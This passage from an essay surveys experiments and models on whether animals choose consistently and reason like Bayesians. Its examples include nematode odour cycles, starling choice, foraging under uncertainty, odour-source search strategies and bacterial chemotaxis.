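An agent that gives each option a fixed value and always chooses the highest passes all three tests. (IIA differs from the VNM independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.) An animal whose values fluctuate at random can fail IIA harmlessly. If a second kind of blue flower is added, for example, most of its visits may be taken from the first blue kind and few from the yellow. But the animal can fail regularity only if its values depend on what else is on offer, because otherwise adding an option can't make an existing one the highest-valued more often.

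Random choice can also produce cycles. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so an animal that picks at random will look transitive three quarters of the time. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamines the psychologist Amos Tversky's classic data on people, along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking.

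### Odour choice in a worm

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with one attractive chemical in two opposite quarters and another in the other two. A drug at each spot immobilised the worms that reached it. After at least an hour, they counted the worms in each quarter. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were seven chemicals at various doses and a plain buffer. In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred the chemical that had attracted them more strongly when tested against buffer.

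The exceptions included a cycle among three odours, trimethylthiazole (TT), isoamyl alcohol (IA) and diacetyl (DA). At particular doses, worms preferred TT to IA and IA to DA, but DA to TT. A group of worms could produce such a cycle even if each worm's preferences were consistent, provided those preferences differed between worms. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen TT over DA, and most chose DA the second time. Full cycles were rare, occurring in about 3% of the 243 triples of different chemicals that could be classified with confidence.

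Another test offered the worms IA, DA and a third option, either buffer or TT. With buffer, about twice as many worms chose IA as DA. With TT, about twice as many chose DA as IA, although only about 10% went to TT. More than half chose DA, a larger share than when IA and DA were the only options. The worms therefore broke regularity as well as IIA.

The cycle seems to arise because one pair of sensory neurons, AWA, responds to both DA and TT. Activity in AWA keeps a worm moving forward, up the gradient of an attractive odour. Other neurons produce a weak repulsion from TT, but the AWA response is normally stronger. If the whole dish smells of DA, though, DA acts on the ODR-10 receptor on AWA, and AWA responds less to TT. The repulsion is then stronger than the attraction, so worms move away from TT. A background of TT leaves their attraction to DA intact. The behaviour of mutants is consistent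 with this account. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided TT even without any DA, while worms without a working ODR-10 receptor approached TT even when the dish smelled of DA.

TT therefore loses to DA because of an interference that does not occur when TT competes with IA. When all three options are in the dish, TT affects the worms' attraction to IA but not to DA, which changes their preference between those two.

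These worms had no training and received no food during the test, so differences in hunger can't explain the result. It is less clear whether breaking the axioms harms them. Bacteria that the worms eat give off some of these odours, so a blend could conceivably indicate different food than either odour alone. The doses may also differ from those in nature.

### Flies and worms that choose consistently

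Fruit flies come closer to a fixed ranking when choosing mates. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave each male a choice between two females from different lines, using ten inbred lines in all. Females from the same line were genetically identical, so the experimenters could repeat every comparison. Ten lines make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the males' choices were transitive in 95% of the triples. The figure was also 95% when the experiment was repeated, and 99% for males from an unrelated strain. It was 100% for ordinary males in the dark and 97% for mutants that could not detect certain female scents.

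The males also seemed to benefit. When Arbuthnott and colleagues excluded one very fertile but unattractive line, males tended to mate with the females that produced more offspring.

However, each male chose only once, so the ranking describes the population, not any individual fly. The females also had a large influence, since the more receptive line usually won. If each line of females accepted males at its own rate, the results would tend to be transitive even if the males had no preferences. With a statistical correction for receptivity, 88% of the triples were still transitive, but the corrected preferences had no relation to the number of offspring. Arbuthnott and colleagues also tested for male preference by measuring how long males stayed near decapitated females, which cannot respond. In four of five pairs, the males tended to stay near the line that had won before, so male preference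 is probably part of the explanation.

Other experiments find that individual animals choose consistently. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive and consistent with a self-referent directional preference* (2013) reports that 36 of 40 female fish chose transitively among three males, when random choice would give about 30. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (2017) reports no violations when mice chose between rewards that differed only in volume or only in probability. This is an easy test because the mice never had to trade one quality for another.

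Pairwise transitivity isn't enough to show that an animal makes trade-offs consistently. If an animal can mix two foods in any proportion, economists test for consistency with the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). In the simplest violation, an animal takes mixture X when it could have had Y with some of its budget left over, and on another occasion takes Y when it could have had X with some left over. Longer cycles of such choices also violate the axiom. A finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of food could have produced all of them.

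Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) applied this test to *C. elegans* in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*. Worms in a microfluidic device could feed from two streams of bacteria of different quality while the experimenters recorded the electrical activity of feeding. Diluting a food works like raising its price, because a worm gets less of it in the same feeding time. The worms' choices satisfied GARP and closely fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers.

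The same species therefore passes one test of coherence and fails another, and both results could come from simple mechanisms. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (2025) found that worms devalue food that is hard to eat, much as economic models of effort predict, plausibly because they leave patches of such food sooner. Suppose that worms leave patches of food i at rate λᵢ and come across every kind of patch equally often. The share of worms on food i is then proportional to 1/λᵢ, so the ratio of worms on food A to worms on food B is λ_B/λ_A, regardless of what else is in the dish. The worms' choices would then be transitive and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), even though no worm compares two foods.

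Coherent choice takes very little computation if the response to each option doesn't depend on the other options. The odour cycle appears where two odours act on the same neuron, which makes the response to one depend on the other.

### Differences in hunger

Many apparent violations in birds could result from differences in hunger. A researcher can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn them by experience. If the options differ in how much food they supply, the training leaves some animals hungrier than others. Preferences can change with hunger without being inconsistent, as when someone prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards.

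Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) tested this on starlings in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one, with a third, inferior option as a decoy. The decoy had two versions, one of which left the birds better fed because it supplied more food over a session.

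When extra food mimicked this difference without any decoy, the better-fed birds had a weaker preference for the larger reward. Six birds trained with the decoys showed the same tendency, and in some comparisons they broke regularity and IIA. Another six had the same decoys but received extra food to equalise their intake, and they showed no violations.

Six birds are too few to show that decoys have no effect of their own, especially since the uncompensated group showed a tendency at p = 0.06. A more telling result is that adding the decoy to a choice, without changing the bird's training, made no detectable difference in either group.

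Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reinterpret two earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, grey jays chose between one raisin a short way inside a tube and three raisins deeper inside, where the risk presumably felt greater. Jays that had just chosen repeatedly between poor options were more willing to go deep. But those jays had collected about 25 raisins beforehand, compared with about 62 for the others, so they had more to gain from a large meal. In the other experiment, hummingbirds shifted towards the most profitable of three flowers when a poor one was available. The poor flower supplied energy about a third more slowly than the best and received about a fifth of the visits, so the birds were probably hungrier when it was available.

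Hunger can affect how consistent an animal's choices are, as well as what it prefers. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) compared monkeys' food choices at different levels of hunger, and one monkey's choices formed several cycles when it was sated. Selection should act only weakly against inconsistencies that appear mainly when an animal has already eaten enough.

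### Foods that come and go

An animal can also break the axioms while getting as much food as possible, with its hunger held constant. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show this with a model in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*. The foods in the model appear and disappear over time, and the animal maximises its long-run rate of food gain. In problems of this kind, the best food i to take is the one with the highest value of

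eᵢ − γ·hᵢ + E[V(foods present afterwards) | foods present now, i].

Here eᵢ is the energy in the food, hᵢ is its handling time, and γ is the best long-run rate of energy gain the animal can achieve, so γ·hᵢ is the energy it gives up by spending that time. V measures how good the animal's prospects are given the foods around it. If the foods present now did not help predict which foods would be present later, each food would have the same score in every comparison, and the animal's choices would be transitive. But a food that is present now is often more likely to be present a minute later, so each food's score depends on which others are present.

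A simpler case with a deadline has the same effect. A shorebird has two minutes before the tide covers its beach. A mussel contains 10 units of energy but takes both minutes to open. A snail contains 6 and takes one minute. If there are snails now, there will still be some in a minute. A crab contains 7 and takes one minute, but any crab the bird ignores will be gone by then.

| Foods present | Best plan | Alternatives |
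|---|---|---|
| Mussel and snails | Two snails: 12 | Mussel: 10 |
| Snails and crab | Crab, then a snail: 13 | Two snails: 12 |
| Crab and mussel | Mussel: 10 | Crab, then nothing: 7 |
| All three | Crab, then a snail: 13 | Two snails: 12; mussel: 10 |

The bird takes snails over a mussel, a crab over snails, and a mussel over a crab, which violates transitivity. It takes the mussel when the only other option is a crab, but takes the crab when snails are also available, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and regularity. An observer who recorded only the bird's first choice would call it irrational, although every choice gives it the most energy available.

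McNamara and colleagues' model has no deadline, but it also produces preference cycles. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* reports that, for some nutritional values of the foods and some chances of their appearing and vanishing, a forager following the best policy chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the forager to a developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be a better buy than house A when only those two are for sale, but A can become the best buy when a third house is also available, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

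Time may also explain why some monkeys are indifferent to extra food. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025, *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*) gave twelve capuchins a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food with a second item. As a group, they preferred to have both. But when they liked the second item much less and the next trial came after 10 seconds, eight of the twelve had no clear individual preference. A monkey still chewing the less-liked item when the next trial begins may lose time it could spend eating something better. But time can't easily be the whole explanation, because five monkeys had no clear preference even when the interval was 30 seconds.

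### Early information that starlings cannot use

In some experiments, the animals do lose food. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between two options, each of which delivered food or nothing after ten seconds. One option delivered food 20% of the time, and a signal immediately showed the bird whether food was coming. The other delivered food 50% of the time, but its signals didn't show whether food was coming. The birds couldn't act on the information, since they had to wait ten seconds either way.

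The starlings chose the informative option 99.9% of the time, so they got 60% less food than they could have. Their choices barely changed when the experimenters lowered that option's chance of food to 15% and then to 10%, where it gave them 80% less food than they could have had. At 5%, they still chose it about three quarters of the time on average, although individual birds varied widely. They abandoned it when it never delivered food. The VNM axioms imply that an agent that prefers food to no food should take the higher chance of food, so the birds violated the axioms unless they also valued the early information itself.

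Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that the birds had learned the odds. When given a choice between the signals themselves, the birds chose the one that guaranteed food over the uninformative ones more than 80% of the time, and chose the one that always meant no food about 5% of the time.

Their explanation is that a wild bird can use such information. A predator that sees its prey escape gives up the chase and looks for something else. Let p be the chance of catching the prey, s the time spent searching, t the length of a chase and h the time needed to handle a catch. The rates of food gain are then

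- p / (s + t + p·h) for a predator that has to finish every chase, and
- p / (s + p·(t + h)) for one that abandons hopeless chases at once.

If search time s is zero, the second formula reduces to 1/(t + h), whatever the chance of success. With ten-second chases and negligible handling time, the informed predator gets one item per ten seconds of chasing, while the uninformed one, which succeeds half the time, gets one per twenty. Because the informed predator's rate doesn't depend on the chance of success, the model also explains why the starlings hardly responded to the lower chances of food. In a further experiment, the information came just before the outcome, too late to save much time even in the wild, and the strong preference for the informative option disappeared.

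The explanation depends heavily on leaving out search time. If search takes ten seconds, the informed predator with a 20% chance needs 60 seconds per item and the uninformed one needs 40, so the starlings' preference would be a mistake in the wild too. With a 20% chance, the informative option is better only if search takes less than about 3.3 seconds. With a 5% chance, the limit is about half a second.

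Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that starlings ignore search time when two options appear together because their decision mechanisms evolved for meeting prey one at a time. How quickly each bird accepted an option on its own predicted which it would choose from a pair. This supports the claim that starlings use a mechanism that needs little computation and works well in the encounters they usually have, but badly in others. It doesn't show that the mechanism is optimal when two prey appear at once. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) argue more generally in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that selection acts on how a rule performs overall, so a good rule can produce bad decisions as a side effect.

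Sensitivity to irrelevant options can even help an agent whose calculations are unreliable. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) model people choosing between gambles with almost the same expected value, such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. A decoy with a 78% chance of $10 has a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than the first gamble, while a decoy with a 62% chance of $13 is worse than the second in both respects. In about 20% of cases in the experiment they model, people switched to whichever gamble was better than the decoy in both respects.

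An agent that calculated expected values perfectly would ignore the decoy. The agent in the model makes noisy estimates of each gamble's expected value and also compares the gambles' probabilities and prizes directly, again with some noise. If a gamble has both a higher probability and a larger prize than another, that is evidence that it is good, and an agent unsure of its own arithmetic should use that evidence. Howes and colleagues find that this agent earns more than one that relies only on its noisy calculations. The extra comparisons also use some of the agent's computational budget, so the result shows that context effects can be worth having, but not that they always come from saving effort.

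### Describing the outcomes more finely

An economist can reply that none of these animals is incoherent, because the experimenters have described the options badly. Herbert Gintis, an economist, made this argument about the 2014 model, BioEd Online reports. The argument is right about the shorebird. If an outcome is everything the bird eats in two minutes, the bird ranks a crab and a snail (13) first, then two snails (12), a mussel (10) and a crab alone (7). It follows that ranking on every beach, and its utility is energy.

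The reply always works if the descriptions can be as detailed as one likes. Suppose the name of each option includes the whole set in which it appeared, so that "crab, with a mussel nearby" and "crab, with snails nearby" count as different options. Then no option appears in more than one set, and a cycle is impossible by definition. This is close to Shah's construction of a utility function for the twitching robot.

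Letting an option's value change from pair to pair leaves far fewer testable predictions, as the worm experiments show. If each of the 28 options has a fixed value, 28 numbers predict all 378 pairwise choices. The strength of the worms' attraction to each chemical on its own correctly predicted more than 85% of those choices. If each option has a separate value in every pair, there are 756 values, and measuring some of them doesn't help predict the rest.

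A finer description of a choice remains testable if it adds something that an experimenter can measure or change. If the shorebird is maximising its total energy, it should prefer crabs to mussels when a crab stays around for the second minute, since two crabs are worth 14, and the cycle should disappear. Hunger passes a similar test in the starlings, whose apparent violations disappeared when the experimenters equalised their intake. The successful predictions about the worms' odour cycle came from knowledge of their sensory neurons. Treating "TT in the presence of DA" as a separate outcome would not have suggested that worms without ODR-10 would keep approaching TT.

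Redescribing what an animal values can also make its choices coherent while obscuring what it loses. A starling that values early information for its own sake, as well as food, may be perfectly coherent, and the timing experiment gives some support for that description. But the starling still gets less food than it could, as does the bee that values flying in circles.

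## Finding food and odour sources with and without a probability map

Starlings lose food by following a crude rule, but whether selection would replace such a rule with explicit probabilities depends on how much an animal would gain from using them. Researchers have computed explicit Bayesian strategies for two problems, an animal surviving a winter with an unreliable food supply and a searcher finding the source of a smell in turbulent air, and measured how much worse simpler strategies do.

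### Judging the food supply by one's own fat

Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018), in *Trust your gut*, model a forager much like a small bird in winter. It has to survive 2,000 time steps of about an hour each. It burns one unit of energy an hour, can store up to 100, and gets five or six from each food item. Good and bad periods alternate at random and last 100 hours on average. An hour of foraging at full intensity has a 70% chance of yielding food in a good period and 30% in a bad one.

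Foraging also exposes the animal to predators. The risk grows with the square of foraging intensity, so two hours at half intensity are half as dangerous as one hour at full intensity. Heavier animals are easier to catch, so storing as much fat as possible is risky too. Higginson and colleagues chose the settings so that survival would be close to the 50–70% typical of small birds in temperate winters.

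The best intensity depends on both the animal's reserves and the food supply. An animal with fewer than 30 units should forage harder in a bad period than in a good one, because otherwise it will starve. With more than 30 units it should do the opposite, living off its fat until food is easier to find. But the animal can't observe directly which kind of period it is in. Higginson and colleagues compared five types of strategy:

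- The perfectly informed animal always knows whether the period is good or bad.
- The Bayesian learner keeps a probability that the period is good and updates it according to whether it finds food.
- The reserve-based animal responds only to its current energy reserves.
- The fixed-bias animal always assumes the same probability of a good period, set to whatever value gives the best survival.
- The pessimist always assumes that the period is bad.

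If the Bayesian learner starts with a 50% probability that it is in a good period, finding food in an hour of full-intensity foraging raises that probability to 70%, and finding none lowers it to 30%. The learner then moves the probability very slightly back towards 50%, because each hour there is a 1% chance that the period has just ended.

Higginson and colleagues calculated the foraging intensities that maximise survival for each type of animal. The perfectly informed animal always survived best, but in most settings the Bayesian and reserve-based animals were well within 5% of it. Survival differed between those two by less than 1% in most settings and by only 0.04% in the default one.

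Fat is such a good guide because, with the default settings, an animal at 40% of full intensity gains 54 units over 100 hours in a good period and loses 34 in a bad one. An animal with large reserves has therefore probably had good conditions recently.

Reserves even give the evidence nearly the right weight. At this intensity, the animal's reserves stay constant if it finds one meal every 5.5 hours. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a good period stays constant if it finds one every 5.2 hours, ignoring the small chance that the period has ended. The two figures are close because an animal that neither fattens nor starves in the long run must find meals about as often as it needs them. An unusually long gap therefore both depletes its reserves and suggests that food is scarce.

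Reserves are much slower to reflect the end of a good period. If an animal enters a bad period with 60 units and keeps foraging at 40% intensity, its reserves take nearly 90 hours to fall to 30. A Bayesian learner can react far sooner if good and bad periods differ enough. If the chance of finding food in an hour at full intensity is 85% in good periods and 15% in bad ones, two hours without food lower the learner's probability of a good period from 50% to 3%. The Bayesian learner therefore keeps a large advantage when the food supply differs greatly between periods and the periods last around 20 hours. If the periods are much shorter, even the Bayesian learner can't learn quickly enough to benefit.

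A sudden change in climate could alter the ranking. Higginson and colleagues also tested animals in environments that changed faster or more slowly than the ones they were adapted to. The perfectly informed animal then often did worse than the Bayesian and reserve-based ones, because it acted on wrong expectations about how long each period would last. The Bayesian learner did better than the reserve-based animal when periods were shorter than expected, and worse when they were much longer.

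The reserve-based animal's best policy takes account of how likely good conditions are at each level of fat, so the animal acts as if it were a Bayesian whose only evidence is its own fat. It is much like Lo and Zhang's animals, which inherit one response to cloudy mornings and another to clear ones. Higginson and colleagues suggest testing whether real animals work this way by manipulating hormones that regulate feeding, such as ghrelin and leptin, separately from an animal's success at finding food. If its foraging follows the hormones, the animal is using the state of its body as a memory of past foraging.

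### The unknown cost of mental machinery

We cannot tell from these figures which strategy would evolve, because that depends on how much energy, tissue and time each mechanism needs, which Higginson and colleagues say nobody can currently measure. They can calculate only the benefit of a more sophisticated mechanism. Selection would favour the mechanism only if its extra needs reduced survival by less than that benefit. In the default setting, the limit for Bayesian learning is 0.04% of survival, compared with the reserve-based rule.

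Even an advantage of 0.04% is enough for selection to outweigh chance in a population of tens of thousands, provided that nothing offsets it. In most of the settings studied, the outcome therefore depends on the size of the offsetting disadvantage, which is unknown.

They illustrate this by giving the reserve-based strategy an arbitrary penalty, the Bayesian strategy twice that penalty, and the fixed bias none. Bayesian learning is then best in some environments with large differences in food supply and moderately short periods, and in some with slight differences and long periods. The reserve-based strategy is best when good and bad periods are about equally common and don't alternate too quickly. In most other environments, it is best not to track the food supply. Where each strategy is best depends on the assumed penalties, and Bayesian learning is best in fewer environments as its relative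 penalty rises.

The reserve-based rule may need few extra resources, because any animal has to sense hunger to avoid starving and so would already have most of the machinery. It is less clear that Bayesian learning needs a lot more, because the learner in this model maintains only one probability. An animal that already had a good memory for other purposes might be able to add Bayesian learning with little extra machinery.

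### Reducing uncertainty about a hidden source

Finding the source of a smell requires a much larger belief state. In still air, a smell gets steadily stronger towards its source, so a searcher can follow the gradient. Turbulence breaks the smell into scattered patches, so a distant searcher detects brief bursts separated by long gaps.

Male moths can nevertheless find females from several hundred metres away (Celani and Panizon, 2024, *Olfactory search*). The timing of the bursts seems to matter a great deal. Repeated pulses keep insects flying upwind, but in a steady, uniform cloud of scent they soon stop advancing and begin *casting*, flying from side to side across the wind, as they do when they lose a scent.

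In *Searching for a source without gradients*, Loisy and Eloy (2021) study a version of the problem without wind. A searcher moves one cell at a time on a grid that contains a hidden source. After each move it detects a random number of odour particles, which is higher on average near the source. The searcher knows how this average depends on distance, and it remembers all its moves and detections. It can therefore maintain a belief state, a map of the probability that the source is in each cell, and update it by Bayes' rule at each step.

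Even with the map, the best move is hard to find. On a grid of only 10 by 10 cells, a search of 100 steps could pass through more different belief states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Loisy and Eloy tried four simple rules, including one that always moves to the neighbouring cell most likely to contain the source, and found them unreliable. The rules typically failed to reach the source in more than 1% of searches, and sometimes in more than 10%.

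*Infotaxis*, which Massimo Vergassola and colleagues proposed in 2007, is a more reliable rule. The searcher measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its map,

H = −Σₓ p(x) · log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the source is in cell x. For each possible move, it works out what it might detect, how each detection would change the map, and what the entropy would be on average. It then makes the move with the lowest expected entropy. This searcher is an explicit Bayesian with a planning horizon of one step.

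Suppose the source is equally likely to be in any of four places, so the entropy is 2 bits. One move would reveal which pair of places contains it, leaving 1 bit. Another would take the searcher to one of the four places and reveal only whether the source is there. This move has a one in four chance of ending the search and otherwise leaves three places, so the expected entropy is 0.75 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits. Infotaxis chooses the first move because it leaves less expected entropy. But if every place is one step from every other, the searcher takes 2.5 steps on average to reach the source with either move.

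Infotaxis minimises entropy as a substitute for what the searcher needs to minimise, which is the time to the source. An infotactic searcher that knows exactly where the source is gets lost, because no move can reduce its uncertainty further. This seldom matters in practice. Loisy and Eloy found that infotaxis failed in fewer than one in a thousand searches in almost all the settings they tried.

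To find out how much faster than infotaxis a search could be, researchers trained neural networks to estimate the remaining search time from the belief state. They enlarged the networks until the results stopped improving, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the final policies were close to optimal. These policies took 20–50% less time than infotaxis when searching along a line, and 5–15% less on a two-dimensional grid. They failed in fewer than one in a million searches.

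Looking further ahead was a less effective way to improve infotaxis. Loisy and Eloy extended its horizon to several steps, although the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. On two-dimensional grids, the search time fell by 3% in one setting and 11% in another, and in the first setting looking five steps ahead was worse than looking one step ahead. Even with a longer horizon, infotaxis maximises the information gained rather than minimising the search time.

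A better estimate of the remaining time helped more. Let D be the average distance to the source according to the map. If the source is equally likely to be in any of 2^H cells and the searcher can jump between them, it needs another 2^(H−1) − 1/2 steps on average to find it. Loisy and Eloy added the two and had the searcher minimise the expected logarithm of

D + 2^(H−1) − 1/2.

This rule looks only one step ahead and needs little more computation than infotaxis. Where the two could be compared, it found the source nearly as fast as the neural networks' policies did, although it became unreliable when the smell was very faint. In this problem, planning far ahead was much less valuable than accurately estimating how promising each belief state was.

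All these searchers need the whole map, perfect memory and an accurate model of how smells spread. Loisy and Eloy consider it implausible that moths or crustaceans perform infotaxis in this form.

### Searching with a few memory states

Engineers have also copied the moths' behaviour. In the *cast-and-surge* rule, a searcher moves upwind whenever it detects the smell. When it loses the smell, it casts from side to side in wider and wider sweeps. It remembers only how many steps it has taken since it last detected the smell.

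A short memory can produce similar behaviour without an engineer writing the rule. *Navigating Complex Environments with Finite-State Controllers* (Verano, 2024) presents work with Emanuele Panizon and Antonio Celani, published in 2023, on searchers that are always in one of a few memory states. A *finite-state controller* gives a probability to each combination of a move and a next memory state, depending on the current memory state and whether the searcher smells anything. With four memory states and four possible moves, the policy has at most 120 adjustable numbers. The searcher only has to remember its current state, which takes two bits, whereas a probability map of the search grid would have about 10,000 entries.

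Verano and colleagues optimised these controllers using measurements of a real smoke plume. With two memory states, the best controller surged upwind after a detection and otherwise drifted back downwind at random. With three, it surged and cast much as moths do. Another three-state controller searched in a different pattern and performed slightly worse. With four states, the controller combined parts of these simpler behaviours. The memory states worked partly as a rough clock and partly as a coarse map of the searcher's position.

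Verano and colleagues' optimisation used a detailed map of how often a searcher would detect the smell at each point, which the searcher itself didn't have. The optimisation adjusted the controller's numbers to reduce the expected search time, and they repeated it from several random starting points because it could get stuck at a poor solution. Natural selection doesn't have such a map either, but many generations of moths flying through real plumes could have had a similar effect to optimising with one.

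Some searchers use no map even during training. In *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence* (Rando, James and colleagues, 2025), the searcher classifies its recent experience by how strong the smell was (five levels) and for what fraction of the time it was present (three levels). It learns by trial and error, in simulated turbulence, which of four moves is best in each of the 15 resulting states, so it needs a table of only 60 values. If it has smelled nothing during the period it remembers, it follows a separate recovery strategy.

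The best memory is long enough that the searcher doesn't give up during the ordinary gaps inside a plume, but short enough that it doesn't fly on after leaving the plume. Rando and colleagues found that setting the memory to the length of the previous gap worked well, including in plumes unlike those used in training. The searcher did best when it also learned its recovery strategy, which was mostly casting across the wind.

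The searcher needs somewhat more memory than the small table takes up, because it also has to store or summarise recent smells and keep a record of intensities to decide what counts as strong. It still needs no belief about where the source is.

*Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026) tests an even simpler searcher, which tracks only the time since its last detection and an estimate of the wind direction. Trial and error determines how it moves at each moment after losing the smell. This searcher reached the source more often than cast-and-surge, the engineers' version of the moth's search, whether it estimated the wind from a short or a long stretch of recent measurements.

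Recurrent neural networks, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, are another alternative to a map. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained such networks to respond to the smell and the current wind direction. According to Rando and colleagues, the networks learned near-optimal strategies, but the plumes had fewer gaps than turbulent plumes typically do. The networks' memory is also much harder to interpret than a controller's.

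| Searcher | What it carries from step to step | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Infotaxis | A probability for every cell | Fails in under 1 in 1,000 searches in almost all settings |
| Near-optimal policy on the same map | A probability for every cell | 5–15% faster than infotaxis on a two-dimensional grid |
| Finite-state controller | One of three or four memory states | Surges and casts much as moths do |
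| Learned response to recent smells | Strength and frequency of recent smells | Reaches the source in realistic turbulence without a map |
| Learned response to elapsed time | Time since last detection, and a wind estimate | Succeeds more often than cast-and-surge |

The rows of the table don't form a single ranking because the search tasks differ. Loisy and Eloy's searchers have no wind and must infer even the direction of the source from their detections. The searchers with little memory all have some information about the wind, so they can head roughly the right way whenever they detect the smell. Their success shows that a few bits of memory can be enough when the wind indicates a direction, but not that so little memory would be enough without it. Following a moth-like path is also not enough to match the search times of a good Bayesian searcher.

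### A probability inside a bacterium

For some problems, a probability takes very little machinery to maintain. In *E. coli*, active receptors on the cell's surface trigger the tumbles that change its direction. In the standard model, the fraction of active receptors is

a = 1 / (1 + e^f), with f = N · (log L − α·m).

Here L is the concentration of a chemical that attracts the cell, N and α are constants, and m is the methylation level, or how many small chemical tags the receptors carry. When the concentration rises, a falls and the cell keeps swimming. The low activity then slowly raises m, which brings a back to its usual level. The cell therefore responds to changes in concentration and gradually stops responding to a constant one.

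Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, ask how an ideal statistician would estimate the cell's direction from noisy measurements of concentration. They simplify the world to one dimension, so the cell is always heading either up or down the gradient and switches direction at random. Let Z be the posterior probability that it is heading down. The optimal estimate changes according to

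dZ/dt = −R·(Z − p̄) + K · Z·(1 − Z) · dY/dt,

where Y is a noisy measurement that increases as the concentration falls. The first term pulls Z back towards p̄, the long-run probability of heading down, at a rate R that depends on how often the cell changes direction. The second term applies the new evidence, with a weight K that is larger when the gradient is steep and the measurements are clean.

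This equation has the same form as the biochemical model when it is written in terms of log odds and the noise is left out. The fraction of active receptors, a, corresponds to Z, the probability of heading the wrong way. The methylation level corresponds to the part of the log odds that comes from prior expectations.

The match in form leads to a testable prediction of how fast methylation should change at each level of receptor activity. Nakamura and Kobayashi found that measurements from real cells agreed well with the predicted curve, including a sharp drop near full activity. They adjusted two parameters to fit the data, so the evidence for the theory comes from the shape of the curve. The fit implies a built-in assumption that the cell heads down the gradient 28% of the time.

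The fitted rate R, however, is only about 0.03 per second, while the observed rate of tumbling implies that the best value is between 0.3 and 1. The cell therefore adjusts as if its direction changed 10 to 30 times less often than it does. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less in their natural surroundings than in the laboratory, or that they used too low a value for N. Raising N from 6 to 20, the highest estimate they mention, would increase R to only about 0.11. They also suggest that selection may have optimised the structure of the network but not its parameters.

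*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (Andrews, Yi and Iglesias, 2006) supports the more general claim that the network filters noise well. It calculates which frequencies the cell should ignore to separate a real gradient from random fluctuations, and the result agreed well with simulations and published experiments. However, a network can filter noise well without representing a probability.

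*E. coli* is a better candidate for an explicit Bayesian than most simple agents, because its receptor activity changes roughly as a posterior probability would and controls what the cell does. But receptor activity is also just the output of a feedback loop that adapts to constant conditions, and it matches the correct posterior only for a cell that turns much less often than real ones seem to. Many response curves can be read as correct inferences about some imagined world, so this resemblance is not enough to show that receptor activity represents a probability. On present evidence, *E. coli* is better described as an approximate as-if Bayesian.

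The result still bears on how much machinery Bayesian inference needs. If receptors and a few other proteins can approximate the posterior for a question with two possible answers, then Higginson and colleagues' learner, which also has to distinguish only two conditions, may not need much neural machinery. Such a protein system would not scale easily to a map of 10,000 possible locations, where replacing the map with a few memory states saves the most computation.

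## Learning rules produced by simulated evolution

Nobody can observe the earlier stages of the selection process that produced *E. coli*'s receptors. When researchers simulate evolution, they can see which learning rules appear first, which ones replace them, and how much better a Bayesian reasoner would have performed.

The rule they most often test is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain how animals associate a signal with a reward. With a single signal, it is the averaging bee's delta rule:

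V_new = V_old + β·(λ − V_old).

V is the bee's estimate of the chance that a flower is full, λ is 1 for a full flower and 0 for an empty one, and β is the learning rate. In *Does natural selection favour the Rescorla-Wagner rule?*, Trimmer, McNamara and colleagues (2012) ask why such a rule should have evolved when it is often not optimal.

Their simulated bumblebees sample flowers one after another and update V each time. A genetic algorithm varies the update rules, which it stores as binary trees. In a tree of this kind, each branching point is an operation such as addition, and each tip is a quantity such as the latest reward. Trees can grow, so the rules can become as complex as selection favours. In a later model on the same framework, Méndez Salinas (2019), in *Artificial neural network models for the evolution of assortative learning*, gives more offspring to bees with more accurate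 estimates. He reports that in Trimmer and colleagues' simulations the delta rule evolved readily, although a different rule performs better:

V_new = V_old + β·(λ − 0.5).

### A tally that ends at the Bayesian answer

The better rule is only a tally. Every full flower adds β/2 to the estimate and every empty one subtracts β/2, whatever the estimate was before. To see why this works, suppose that all fill rates are equally likely, that V starts at 0.5, and that only the estimate after n flowers affects fitness. If s of those flowers were full, the posterior bee's estimate is

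(s + 1)/(n + 2) = 0.5 + (s − n/2)/(n + 2).

The right-hand side is the tally with β = 1/(n + 2), so the bee finishes with the Bayesian estimate. Its earlier estimates are wrong. If n is ten and the first flower is full, the tally rises from 0.5 to 0.54, while the Bayesian estimate rises to 0.67. If the bee continued past ten flowers and the first thirteen were all full, it would estimate the chance of nectar at more than 1.

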